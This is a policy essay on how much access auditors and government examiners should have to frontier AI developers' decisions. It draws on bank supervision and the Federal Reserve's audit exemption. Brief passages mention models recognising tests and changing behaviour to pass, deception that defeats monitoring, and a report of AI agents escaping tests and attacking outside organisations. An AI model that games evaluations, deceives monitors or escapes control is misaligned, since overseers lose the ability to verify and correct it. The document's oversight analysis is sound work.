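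In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo intends to carry out training assessments itself, so it would gain from a rule requiring them, but its argument doesn't depend on who carries them out. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, agreed to a scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

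Final tests also become weaker evidence if models recognise them. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models changing their behaviour to pass. If that happens more often, auditors will have to rely more on records of what the company saw earlier.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe in detail what an auditor would see at each of their four assurance levels. The table shows the parts that concern a company's decisions.

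| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor sees of the company's decisions | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff, a few documents about the audited system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Decision records, release checklists and escalation logs; interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
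| 3: high | Several years | Any system, process or decision; continuing access to relevant messages about safety and security | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

At level 1, an auditor reviewing the shortened pathogen test would probably learn that the company ran a test and accept its word that the test was adequate. At level 2, the auditor could compare the original plan with the release checklist and interview the product manager who wanted the earlier date. At level 3, the auditor would review major decisions as the company made them, and might learn of the cut in time to object.

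At level 3, every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to leave it out, so a developer with a broad subject exemption could hardly reach that level. A level 2 audit could go ahead with the exemption, but its conclusions depend on the assumption that the areas the auditor sampled are representative of the rest. That assumption is hard to defend if the company has removed a whole subject from the sample.

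Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier systems generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways of protecting secrets. That timetable looks optimistic given SecureBio's four days with Astra, although SecureBio was testing a model and not auditing a company.

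### Access in compliance reviews

Even the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose can require a good deal of access. Their paper sorts the information a reviewer might use into structural, procedural, operational and technical types, and each type would reveal quite different things about the pathogen test.

Structural information, such as the published framework and the organisation chart, would show that a safety committee exists. Procedural information, such as internal reports, might show that the company had planned four weeks of testing. The reviewer would probably need operational information from staff interviews to learn that the company cut the test short, and why. Technical information, including monitoring systems and code, could confirm how long the test ran.

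The least demanding version they suggest would use structural information alone, and the company wouldn't have to delay anything in response to the findings. A reviewer with only that information would be unlikely to notice the cut. The most comprehensive version uses all four kinds of information, takes place every year, and delays certain actions until the company complies with the key parts of its framework. An intermediate version uses internal documents and interviews, and might well be enough for this case.

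Another advantage of interviews is that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they haven't reported to senior management, according to research cited by Homewood and colleagues. A scientist who thinks five days was too short may never have written this down but could still tell a reviewer.

Their advice on security is harder to reconcile with an effect-based scope. They suggest that a company can reduce the risk of leaks by being selective about what it shares. The risk is real, and they cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. But a company that selects the documents can leave out the awkward ones. Their other suggestions, such as vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and providing supervised reading rooms, protect the same information without letting the company choose what reviewers see.

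### The evaluators' letter

In September 2026, AI researchers and evaluators published a letter on how outside examiners should work. It had more than 100 signatories on 18 September, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It later had more than 200. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

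The letter asks developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety employees. It says evaluators should have full editorial control over what they publish, and should disclose and meaningfully reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, an evaluator shouldn't belong to or answer to a frontier developer, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

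These conditions respond to evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal mandate would change this. An evaluator in that position may not insist on seeing a commercial record, even if it isn't formally exempt.

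Equal access would let the evaluator see a lot, but only what the safety staff can see. If executives keep launch plans from their own safety team, an evaluator with the same access won't see them either. An effect-based test would let the evaluator ask for the plan because it changed the length of safety testing, even if the safety team hadn't received a copy.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

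Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. One of his proposals was that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and whether models behave as their developers intend.

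Anthropic committed to this and, six days later, named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators will be able to watch models during training, speak directly to staff, and "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". This is close to what an effect-based scope requires, because it includes deployment decisions, which may well be commercial. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

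Anthropic said that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report what they find. Access "comparable to an employee's" is ambiguous, because the chief executive can read board minutes that a junior engineer usually can't. An evaluator with an engineer's access might follow a training run closely and still not learn why the board approved a release.

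The choice of Accenture drew criticism because it was already doing business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had formed a joint group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to business customers, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). This appears to break the letter's condition about other significant business. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the evaluations, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. NPR notes that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

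A more independent arrangement may follow. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was in talks with METR, which would use its own funding for parts of the embedded work. Critics have questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no money from AI companies, but has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their employees. The deal with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

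According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside evaluators similar access, while NPR describes him only as interested in such a setup. This would be a large change from OpenAI's earlier practice. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early versions of the model to assess particular capabilities, such as planning laboratory work or carrying out cyberattacks. That kind of access helps to establish a model's capabilities but doesn't include the meetings where executives decide how to respond to them.

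Both pledges are voluntary, so a company could narrow the access or end it. Still, they weaken the argument that a developer can't give outsiders access to its commercial decisions. Anthropic has offered to let a consulting firm follow deployment decisions, and that firm plans to do similar work for other AI developers.

### Where "safety-relevant" ends

Almost any decision at an AI company could affect safety. A pay freeze might make a good security engineer leave, and a new office might separate the safety team from the people it needs to persuade. If an auditor could demand the records of every decision that might conceivably affect risk, the audit's scope would have no limit, and the company could reasonably complain that it didn't know what the law required.

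Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to concentrate on harms that can be traced directly to something the company did or failed to do. They leave out broader changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. This limit doesn't exclude the pay freeze, because if an engineer left over it, the departure could contribute directly to a theft of model weights.

A materiality threshold would help more than an exemption by subject. Financial auditors pursue only errors large enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. In an AI audit, a decision might be material if it could noticeably change the chance or severity of a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that precisely, so a workable rule would probably list the kinds of decisions that count, such as those that shorten or cancel a planned safety test, weaken a safeguard, take people or computing power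 from safety work, overrule a written objection, or give new users access to a model.

Under that rule, the pay freeze would normally fall outside the audit's scope, and the decision to move the two biologists would fall inside it. People would still disagree about some cases, such as whether a two-day cut to a four-week test matters. But these disagreements are about what a decision did, so the auditor can test them against evidence much more easily than a disagreement about whether a meeting was "strategic".

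The threshold is also awkward to apply, because somebody must know roughly what a decision did before judging whether it is material. If only the company knows, the company makes the initial judgment. One remedy is to give the auditor an index of major decisions, with the date, the people involved and a sentence on what changed. The auditor could then ask about an entry that the company considered immaterial.

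### Whether auditors have the skill

An auditor with access to every record may still lack the expertise to understand them. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who founded a company that sells AI assurance, argue that no existing profession is ready for the Illinois audits. Like Latham & Watkins, they say the expertise is split between accounting firms and AI specialists. They add that many specialist laboratories have research relationships with the companies they would audit, which they claim Illinois forbids. That claim is too broad, because a research partnership may not involve the financial interest that the act prohibits.

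Wider audits also require more kinds of expertise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. "It's a mess," she said. Judging a committee's deliberations could be harder still. An auditor who has never run a pathogen test might mistake an ordinary technical disagreement for a suppressed warning, or miss a warning that really was suppressed.

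Combining different experts is part of the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for subjects such as biology and security, and Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. These teams may be slow to arrange. NPR reports that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and people who know enough about the technology have often worked with the developers.

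A bounded audit also leaves few questions that need a specialist. An accountant can establish that a committee never answered a written objection, and a biologist is needed only to judge whether the objection was sound. The need for specialists is a reason to match auditors' conclusions to their skills. It applies equally to technical tests, which nobody proposes to exempt because they are difficult.

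### Cost, staged access and sampling

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. For the smallest company the Illinois act covers, $5 million would be 1% of annual revenue, which is substantial but probably bearable. Homewood and colleagues point out that, besides the fees, executives and staff must give up their time, and company lawyers may have to check documents before the reviewer sees them. A company whose records are scattered across many teams would have to pay for a longer review.

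Staged access can limit these drawbacks. An auditor might start with the plan for the pathogen test, the logs and the final approval. If the plan and the logs both show four weeks of testing, there may be no reason to read anyone's messages. If the logs show only five days, the auditor can ask for the minutes, and then for the message thread if the minutes don't explain the change. The auditor would need few sensitive records for most launches, but the company would know that a discrepancy could lead the auditor to request any of them.

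Some technical access can be made safer too. In August 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models inside a secure computing environment, so that Google couldn't read the test questions and AVERI couldn't copy the model. MINT Research reports that the parties still couldn't inspect all the code, and that Google's own services helped verify the setup. This approach suits automated tests but is less useful for meeting minutes, which somebody has to read to find out whether a committee ignored a warning.

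Sampling reduces the work further, but a subject exemption can make the sample less likely to include the decisions that matter. Suppose a company records 400 decisions before a launch, and in eight of them a manager overrules an objection from the safety team. An auditor who examines 40 at random has about a 57% chance of finding at least one of the eight. The auditor could improve those odds by reading every decision that meets a materiality threshold and sampling only the rest. But if the company can file five of the eight under an exempt subject, the auditor never sees those five in the index, and a random sample of 40 has only about a 27% chance of including at least one of the other three.

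## The case for government examiners in place of private auditors

The narrow scope of a private audit would do less harm if someone else could examine what the audit leaves out. Some legislators and policy researchers would give this job to public officials, who can hold security clearances, have the legal power to demand records, and must by law keep them secret. Those officials could then review a developer's most sensitive discussions even if the developer withheld them from a private auditor.

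### How bank examiners work

Bank supervision is the best working example. US federal examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They examine most banks on site every 12 to 18 months and keep teams at the largest ones all year. They read board minutes, loan committee files, and internal audit reports. They also routinely assess commercial strategy, because a bank that grows too fast may fail.

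Suppose a bank's risk committee relaxes its limits on property loans although two members object in writing. A government examiner can read the objections, ask the chair why the committee overruled them, and press the bank to reconsider. An examiner with the same powers at an AI developer could read any objections to the release that the committee approved after five days of pathogen tests, question the chair, and press the developer to reconsider.

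The examiner's findings mostly stay secret. Examination reports and ratings are "confidential supervisory information" that belongs to the regulator, and even the bank generally may not publish it. The federal Freedom of Information Act specifically exempts the reports from disclosure. If someone suing the bank asks for them, the regulator can claim the bank examination privilege, which covers examiners' opinions and the bank's replies to them. The privilege doesn't cover plain facts, and a judge can override it if the other side's need is great enough.

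Large banks must also hire private accountants to audit their accounts. These accountants examine less than the government does, but the banks must give them the government's latest examination report.

### Privileged documents

In 2006 Congress let banks give privileged information to regulators during supervision without losing the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). If a bank's lawyers warned that a loan programme was illegal, the examiner could read the warning, and a customer who later sued could not argue that the bank had waived the privilege by sharing it. An AI developer that voluntarily showed similar advice to a private auditor would probably waive attorney-client privilege.

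However, this protection comes from the statute, and a company doesn't get it merely by showing documents to a public official. The telecoms company Qwest gave about 220,000 pages of privileged documents to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission under confidentiality agreements. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that Qwest had waived its privilege, so investors suing the company could have the documents too. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree.

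Section 1828(x) applies only to banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A developer that gave a memo from its lawyers to an intelligence agency or the Commerce Department couldn't rely on that section. Congress would have to write a similar clause for AI.

A developer's lawyers might still hesitate to hand over a privileged document, because section 1828(x) doesn't preserve the privilege against the regulator that receives it. If a law for AI developers copied that section, the government could use a memo on the shortened pathogen test in its own case against the developer. American bank regulators say they can demand privileged documents, but some banks' lawyers dispute this, and the section doesn't settle the question.

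### Proposals for mandatory review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, is one of the main advocates of compulsory government review. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. Gottheimer welcomed the order that day but objected that it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). He wanted developers to give the government access to models with dangerous capabilities before release, and said this "shouldn't be optional". In August, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations, his office called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

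Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of the reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to judge whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

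Gottheimer accepts that outside testers can help developers, but thinks the testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," he said when he announced the bill in September, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

The idea predates this bill. In 2024 five senators from both parties proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants an enforcement office in the department. The Miami Herald reports that the group would require companies to pass a government review before winning government contracts.

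AI companies have made their own proposals. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. A few days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

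Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology questions another part of OpenAI's blueprint, its reliance on private assessors certified by CAISI. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that certified private assessors are useful when the government has too many assessments to do itself, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. There are only about five frontier developers, so government officials could perhaps start sooner, and they would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its assessor. They would also work closer to classified information. For example, an official with access to intelligence on secret weapons programmes might recognise a dangerous answer that a private biologist would think harmless.

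These proposals cover less of a company's internal deliberation than bank supervision does. Gottheimer's bill comes closest, because "deployment plans" could include a launch schedule that shortened a safety test. But the NSA would review what a model can do, so a developer could hand over the schedule and argue that the committee's minutes, with their two written objections, are irrelevant to that review. The bill also covers only weapons and cyberattacks, which leaves out a model that evades its developer's control unless it does so by a cyberattack.

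### What the AI institutes may see now

CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The first two, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. No British statute entitles the UK AI Security Institute to access models or documents.

Some developers have given the institutes more access than a customer gets. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given British testers versions of its models that don't refuse requests, and some of its internal policy guidance. Anthropic said it had given both institutes prototypes of its safeguards and documents on how they worked. These materials help testers find a way around a filter, but they don't show who decided the filter was good enough. Neither institute has announced a right to read committee minutes or internal messages.

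The June executive order did little to change this. It directed several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models, and developers may give the government access up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or clearance. The European Commission, by contrast, can already compel developers to let it evaluate their models.

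### Political interference

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that this forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

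People who distrust an administration that acts in this way may not want it to read a developer's internal arguments as well. An official who wanted to punish a company could leak an embarrassing message or threaten to delay its next model. Banks have complained of similar pressure. Critics accused examiners of citing vague "reputation risk" to make banks drop lawful but unpopular customers, and in 2025 federal regulators announced they would stop using that category. Such pressure is harder to expose because a bank generally can't publish the examiner's letter.

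Supporters of government examination can answer that officials restricted Anthropic's models without any mandatory review, so refusing to create one wouldn't remove the danger. A statute might reduce it by listing the grounds on which officials may act, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal to a court. Khan similarly wants public consultation on changes to binding requirements and wants officials to have to state their reasons.

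Gottheimer's deadline helps here, since a hostile official couldn't hold up a model indefinitely by leaving the review unfinished. But the same rule lets a dangerous model through if the NSA is too busy to finish in time. Khan criticizes a similar deadline in OpenAI's blueprint for this reason and suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. Gottheimer's bill allows one extension, after which the developer may proceed.

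### Staff and capture

CAISI's legal footing is weak for an agency that might have to supervise the largest AI developers. Congress had not formally authorised it by June, when two House members proposed doing so and giving it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Running the tests is comparatively cheap, but Khan thinks the main difficulties at that level of funding would be hiring experts who can earn far more in industry and building classified computing facilities.

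The number of reviews looks manageable. If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, the pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, the government would receive about 17 models a year. If each review took 30 days, one or two would be under way on an average day. Substantial modifications would add more reviews, perhaps many more. But the government would need a permanent team for each developer to read its deliberations all year, as examiners do at the largest banks.

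Private auditors would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as government, so the shortage of experts is only a partial argument for preferring private auditors. The Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, sees a benefit in government AI experts because they may help regulators write more careful rules. It supports building up CAISI in its current role, as a basis for voluntary cooperation.

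Hiring those experts also creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Many would come from AI developers and might hope to return. Khan therefore recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before officials can go back to industry. Banking law already makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they recently examined. Khan also worries that CAISI would develop its tests with the developers. If the companies decide what counts as a dangerous score, an official who applies the test honestly may still reach the result the companies prefer. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the government.

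Public officials have a clear advantage over a private auditor because the company can't dismiss them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees on those banks, but a bank can't negotiate the scope of an examination or withhold the fee over a bad report. This seems a better safeguard than asking an auditor to ignore that the company decides whether to hire it again next year.

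### Findings that stay secret

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and had not acted forcefully enough on those they found. Wide access had let examiners see many of the problems, but their warnings were secret. Most depositors and investors knew nothing of them, so outsiders couldn't press the bank or its regulator to fix the problems.

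Banks have a special reason for this secrecy, because bad news can make depositors withdraw their money and ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. AI developers don't face such runs. Their reasons for secrecy are to protect trade secrets and to withhold security flaws and information that could help someone build a weapon, and an examiner can usually leave these details out of a published conclusion.

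Supporters of government review have proposed making some information public. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wants a federal body to scrutinise models and inform the public about their risks. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would publish the findings of each government evaluation and how they responded. Bank regulators already publish their formal enforcement orders. A law could also keep the private audit and its public summary alongside the government's report.

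Reviews before release can leave the public less informed in another way. According to Encode, an AI policy organisation, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that they would lengthen the time when companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine. Toner pointed out that many of the most worrying risks come from developers' internal use of models, which a barrier to release doesn't prevent. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wants monitoring to continue after release.

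This is a serious problem for Gottheimer's bill, since a developer could use a model internally for months before the NSA's review began. It is less of a problem for bank-style examination, because an examiner already at the company could ask about a model as soon as engineers there began to use it.

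## Whether an exemption for one subject can hide safety decisions

Government examiners can read almost everything inside a private bank, but Congress's auditors may not examine how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates. This restriction, in section 714(b) of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, is the clearest American precedent for exempting a subject from an audit. Nearly fifty years of disputes over it help to predict what would happen if audits of an AI developer exempted its commercial strategy.

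### The Federal Reserve exemption

The auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and normally has unrestricted access to federal agencies' records. Before 1978, its audits of the Fed were mostly limited to the Fed's work as the Treasury's agent. After some large banks failed, Congress ordered a special study of bank supervision, and the study began in 1976. In *Federal Reserve*, Socolar (1989) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the Fed and two other agencies gave the auditors unlimited access to their bank examination reports. In return, GAO promised to disclose nothing about particular banks, their officers or their customers.

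A 1977 bill, H.R. 2176, proposed to make such audits permanent. According to GAO, which supported the bill, the audits would not cover transactions on behalf of foreign central banks, deliberations on monetary policy, or open market transactions (purchases and sales of securities) that the Fed conducted to promote employment, production and purchasing power. The Fed still objected. Coldwell (1977), a member of its Board of Governors, called the bill the first significant step toward compromising the central bank's independent judgement, and noted that the Fed had opposed similar proposals for 25 years.

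Congress passed the Federal Banking Agency Audit Act in July 1978 with wider restrictions than these. GAO's audits of the Fed may not include:

1. transactions for or with a foreign central bank, a foreign government or a nonprivate international financing organisation
2. "deliberations, decisions, or actions on monetary policy matters", including open market operations, bank reserves and loans to banks through the Fed's discount window
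3. transactions that the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest-rate policy, has directed
4. any part of a discussion or communication among the Fed's governors, officers and employees "related to" the first three clauses.

Clause 1 covers a loan of dollars to the European Central Bank even if the loan has nothing to do with interest rates. Clause 2 covers the debate over a monetary policy, the decision, and what the Fed does to carry it out. Clause 3 depends only on who directed the transaction, whatever its subject. Clause 4 adds emails and phone calls about any of these. Congress did not define monetary policy in the section or name anyone to decide whether a particular matter counts as monetary policy.

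### What the exemption kept out

A central bank carries out its policy largely by buying assets, so an exemption for policy removed most of the Fed's balance sheet from GAO's audits. Bowsher, then head of GAO, calculated in *Federal Reserve System Audits* (1993) that about 90% of the reserve banks' $368 billion in assets came from exempt operations. GAO had complained in the 1970s that it did not see how it could "satisfactorily audit the Federal Reserve System" under such terms, according to the Cato Institute, which favours repeal. An exemption for commercial strategy could cover a similar share of an AI developer's decisions, because the model is both the product and the source of the risk.

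GAO often found ways around the restrictions, and Socolar described three cases. For a 1982 study of how monetary policy affected housing, the auditors used public information and sources outside the Fed. In 1984 they investigated a leak from the Open Market Committee by arranging to interview everyone in the Fed who had access to the committee's data. To test the New York Fed's accounting for Treasury securities, they devised a method that hid the names of foreign governments. Socolar and Bowsher both said GAO had done significant audits despite the limits.

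But two of these solutions needed the Fed's cooperation, and Bowsher was less optimistic about some other requests. A House committee had asked about the Fed's daily securities auctions, its foreign currency trades, and its safeguards against leaks of inside information from them. Bowsher thought the exemption would seriously limit any study of these that needed data on actual transactions. The safeguards are the most telling example. Protecting information is a security question, but these safeguards became hard to audit because the information happened to concern monetary policy.

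In 2010 GAO and the Fed disagreed about a lending programme called TALF. The New York Fed could lend investors up to $200 billion to buy securities backed by car loans, credit-card debt and similar assets, and the Treasury had pledged $20 billion against losses. The Fed considered TALF part of monetary policy, because it had cut its main interest rate almost to zero and needed another way to get credit to borrowers. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), the exemption for monetary policy therefore prohibited an audit of the New York Fed's role. GAO did not assess the New York Fed's internal controls, or how agents and auditors certified that borrowers followed the rules.

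The Fed argued that the law did not limit the audit in the way GAO thought, and it voluntarily gave GAO documents and access to staff. GAO read the exemption more broadly than the Fed did, relying on the Fed's own description of TALF. A private auditor who feared a lawsuit from an AI developer might be just as cautious.

GAO could still audit the Treasury's side. It found that the Treasury and the New York Fed had sometimes reached different conclusions about how much money borrowers should put in themselves, and that nobody had clearly documented how they resolved the differences. GAO had no right to search the New York Fed's files for the explanation.

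### What GAO found once it had access

Congress had already made one exception in 2009, for emergency loans to a single company. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, ordered a one-time audit of the Fed's emergency programmes since December 2007, which had peaked at more than $1 trillion in loans. The audit covered dollar swaps with foreign central banks and $1.25 trillion in purchases of mortgage securities, both of which the exemption would otherwise have excluded.

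GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) reported weaknesses in contracting, conflicts of interest and record-keeping. The reserve banks awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million and awarded eight of the ten largest without competition, mostly because of the emergency. The New York Fed's rules did not specifically stop its employees from owning shares in some of the companies it was rescuing. Reserve banks restricted at least 30 institutions' access to one lending programme, but for a few programmes they had no specific procedures for imposing or documenting such limits. In 2009 the New York Fed let one borrower keep using a programme after a rule change had probably made the borrower ineligible. Staff said they had consulted the Board in Washington, but there was no record of the conversation.

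The programmes that had closed had made no losses, and neither the Fed's outside auditors nor its internal ones had reported significant accounting problems. GAO made seven recommendations, which the Board agreed would be useful. Still, an exemption meant to protect judgements about the economy had also made it hard to examine ordinary controls, such as share-ownership rules and records of phone calls, which few people would describe as monetary policy.

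Dodd-Frank also created a permanent exception, now section 714(f). It lets GAO audit discount-window loans, open market transactions and emergency lending programmes open to many borrowers, but "solely for the purposes of assessing" a list of questions. These concern operations and internal controls, whether collateral protects taxpayers, whether the Fed unfairly favoured some participants, and how it uses contractors. GAO can examine whether a programme unfairly favoured one bank, but not whether the Fed should have created the programme.

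GAO must also withhold borrowers' names, even from Congress, until the Fed publishes them or, for an emergency programme, until a year after the programme formally ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2014) explains the concern that naming borrowers could cause runs on them or discourage them from asking for help. Delaying disclosure addresses this concern while still letting the auditor examine the loans.

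### Attempts at repeal

Some members of Congress wanted to remove the restrictions. In May 2010 the Senate rejected an amendment for a broad audit and unanimously approved a narrower one that left monetary policy exempt. Central Banking's *Fed could win fight on monetary policy audit* reported that House Democrats had signalled they would accept the Senate's version. After the 2011 audit, a House subcommittee held a hearing on further oversight, according to POGO's *Three Takeaway Lessons from the GAO Audit of the Federal Reserve*. The House passed repeal bills by large majorities in 2012 and 2014, but the Senate did not take them up. In January 2016 a similar bill won 53 votes in the Senate, seven short of the 60 it needed to proceed.

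Opponents of repeal say that politicians would use audits to push for lower interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2016) quotes Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, warning of "real-time second guessing of policy decisions" under another bill. The report adds that most economists think political independence leads to better policy, partly because markets find an independent central bank more credible. Opponents can also point out that the Fed is already audited. For example, the Fed says that Deloitte and Touche audits the financial statements of the companies the Fed set up for emergency lending in 2008.

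Supporters reply that the Fed exercises powers that belong to Congress. *Central Bank Undersight* (Levin and Skinner, 2024) argues that the Constitution obliges Congress to effectively oversee the monetary powers it delegated. Long before, Socolar and Bowsher of GAO had both suggested a compromise. If Congress lifted the restrictions, they proposed, it should delay GAO's access to sensitive information and require GAO to keep it confidential. GAO could then assess decisions afterwards without monitoring officials while they made them.

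This compromise addresses Yellen's point about timing fairly well, but not the whole objection. GAO mostly audits what members of Congress ask it to, so a senator angry about high interest rates could demand a review of the last increase to discourage the next one.

The argument for the Fed's exemption doesn't easily apply to AI developers. That exemption protects Fed officials from pressure by the elected politicians their auditor works for. A developer's private auditor isn't employed by politicians. Commercial pressure is the most likely to distort a developer's safety decisions, and an exemption for commercial strategy would hide that pressure from the auditor.

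### How wording decides the reach of an exemption

A clause can exempt records, decisions or deliberations, and the choice affects what an auditor can learn about, for example, the pathogen test that a committee cut to five days. If the law exempts "records" of commercial strategy, the auditor can still interview the people who were in the room. If it exempts "deliberations", the auditor can learn what the committee decided but not what anyone said about it. If it exempts "decisions", the auditor might not be able to learn that the test was cut.

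Courts have had to separate discussion from decisions under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court let a federal agency withhold discussion that came before a decision, but made it release memos explaining its final decisions not to pursue complaints. Minutes are hard to classify under such a rule because they usually contain both discussion and a decision.

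The second clause of section 714(b) covers deliberations "on" monetary policy, while the fourth covers communications "related to" it. Courts usually assume that different words in one statute mean different things, so "related to" should cover more. But when GAO declined to audit TALF, it used the fourth clause's phrase for deliberations as well, describing the ban as covering deliberations and decisions "related to" monetary policy.

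The phrase "relating to" can be read very broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from enforcing rules "relating to" airline rates blocked state guidelines on fare advertising, even though the guidelines did not set fares. By the same reasoning, an email about a test schedule could relate to commercial strategy because the schedule affects the launch.

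Three years later, in *New York State Conference of Blue Cross v. Travelers*, the court refused to read similar words as broadly as possible. A federal law overrode state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, and New York had imposed surcharges on hospital bills that made some plans more expensive. The court upheld the surcharges, reasoning that everything is related to everything else if one looks hard enough, so judges have to consider what the legislators were trying to achieve. An auditor could cite *Travelers* to argue that legislators don't pass an audit law to hide how a company cut its safety tests.

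Using a shorter word such as "on" in an exemption protects an auditor less than it seems to. In *Lamar, Archer & Cofrin v. Appling* (2018), a client had misled his law firm about an expected tax refund. The Supreme Court held that a statement about this single asset was a statement "respecting" his financial condition. A court could similarly treat a discussion of one launch date as a deliberation "on" commercial strategy.

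How narrowly courts read an exception depends on the statute, though lawyers often say that courts read exceptions narrowly. An auditor would cite *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), which concerned a law that keeps drivers' personal data private, with an exception for use "in connection with" litigation. The Supreme Court held that lawyers could not use the exception to find new clients, because a broad reading would defeat the law's main purpose. A developer would cite *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), in which the Court rejected the idea that exemptions from overtime pay deserve a narrow reading and said they should get a "fair" one.

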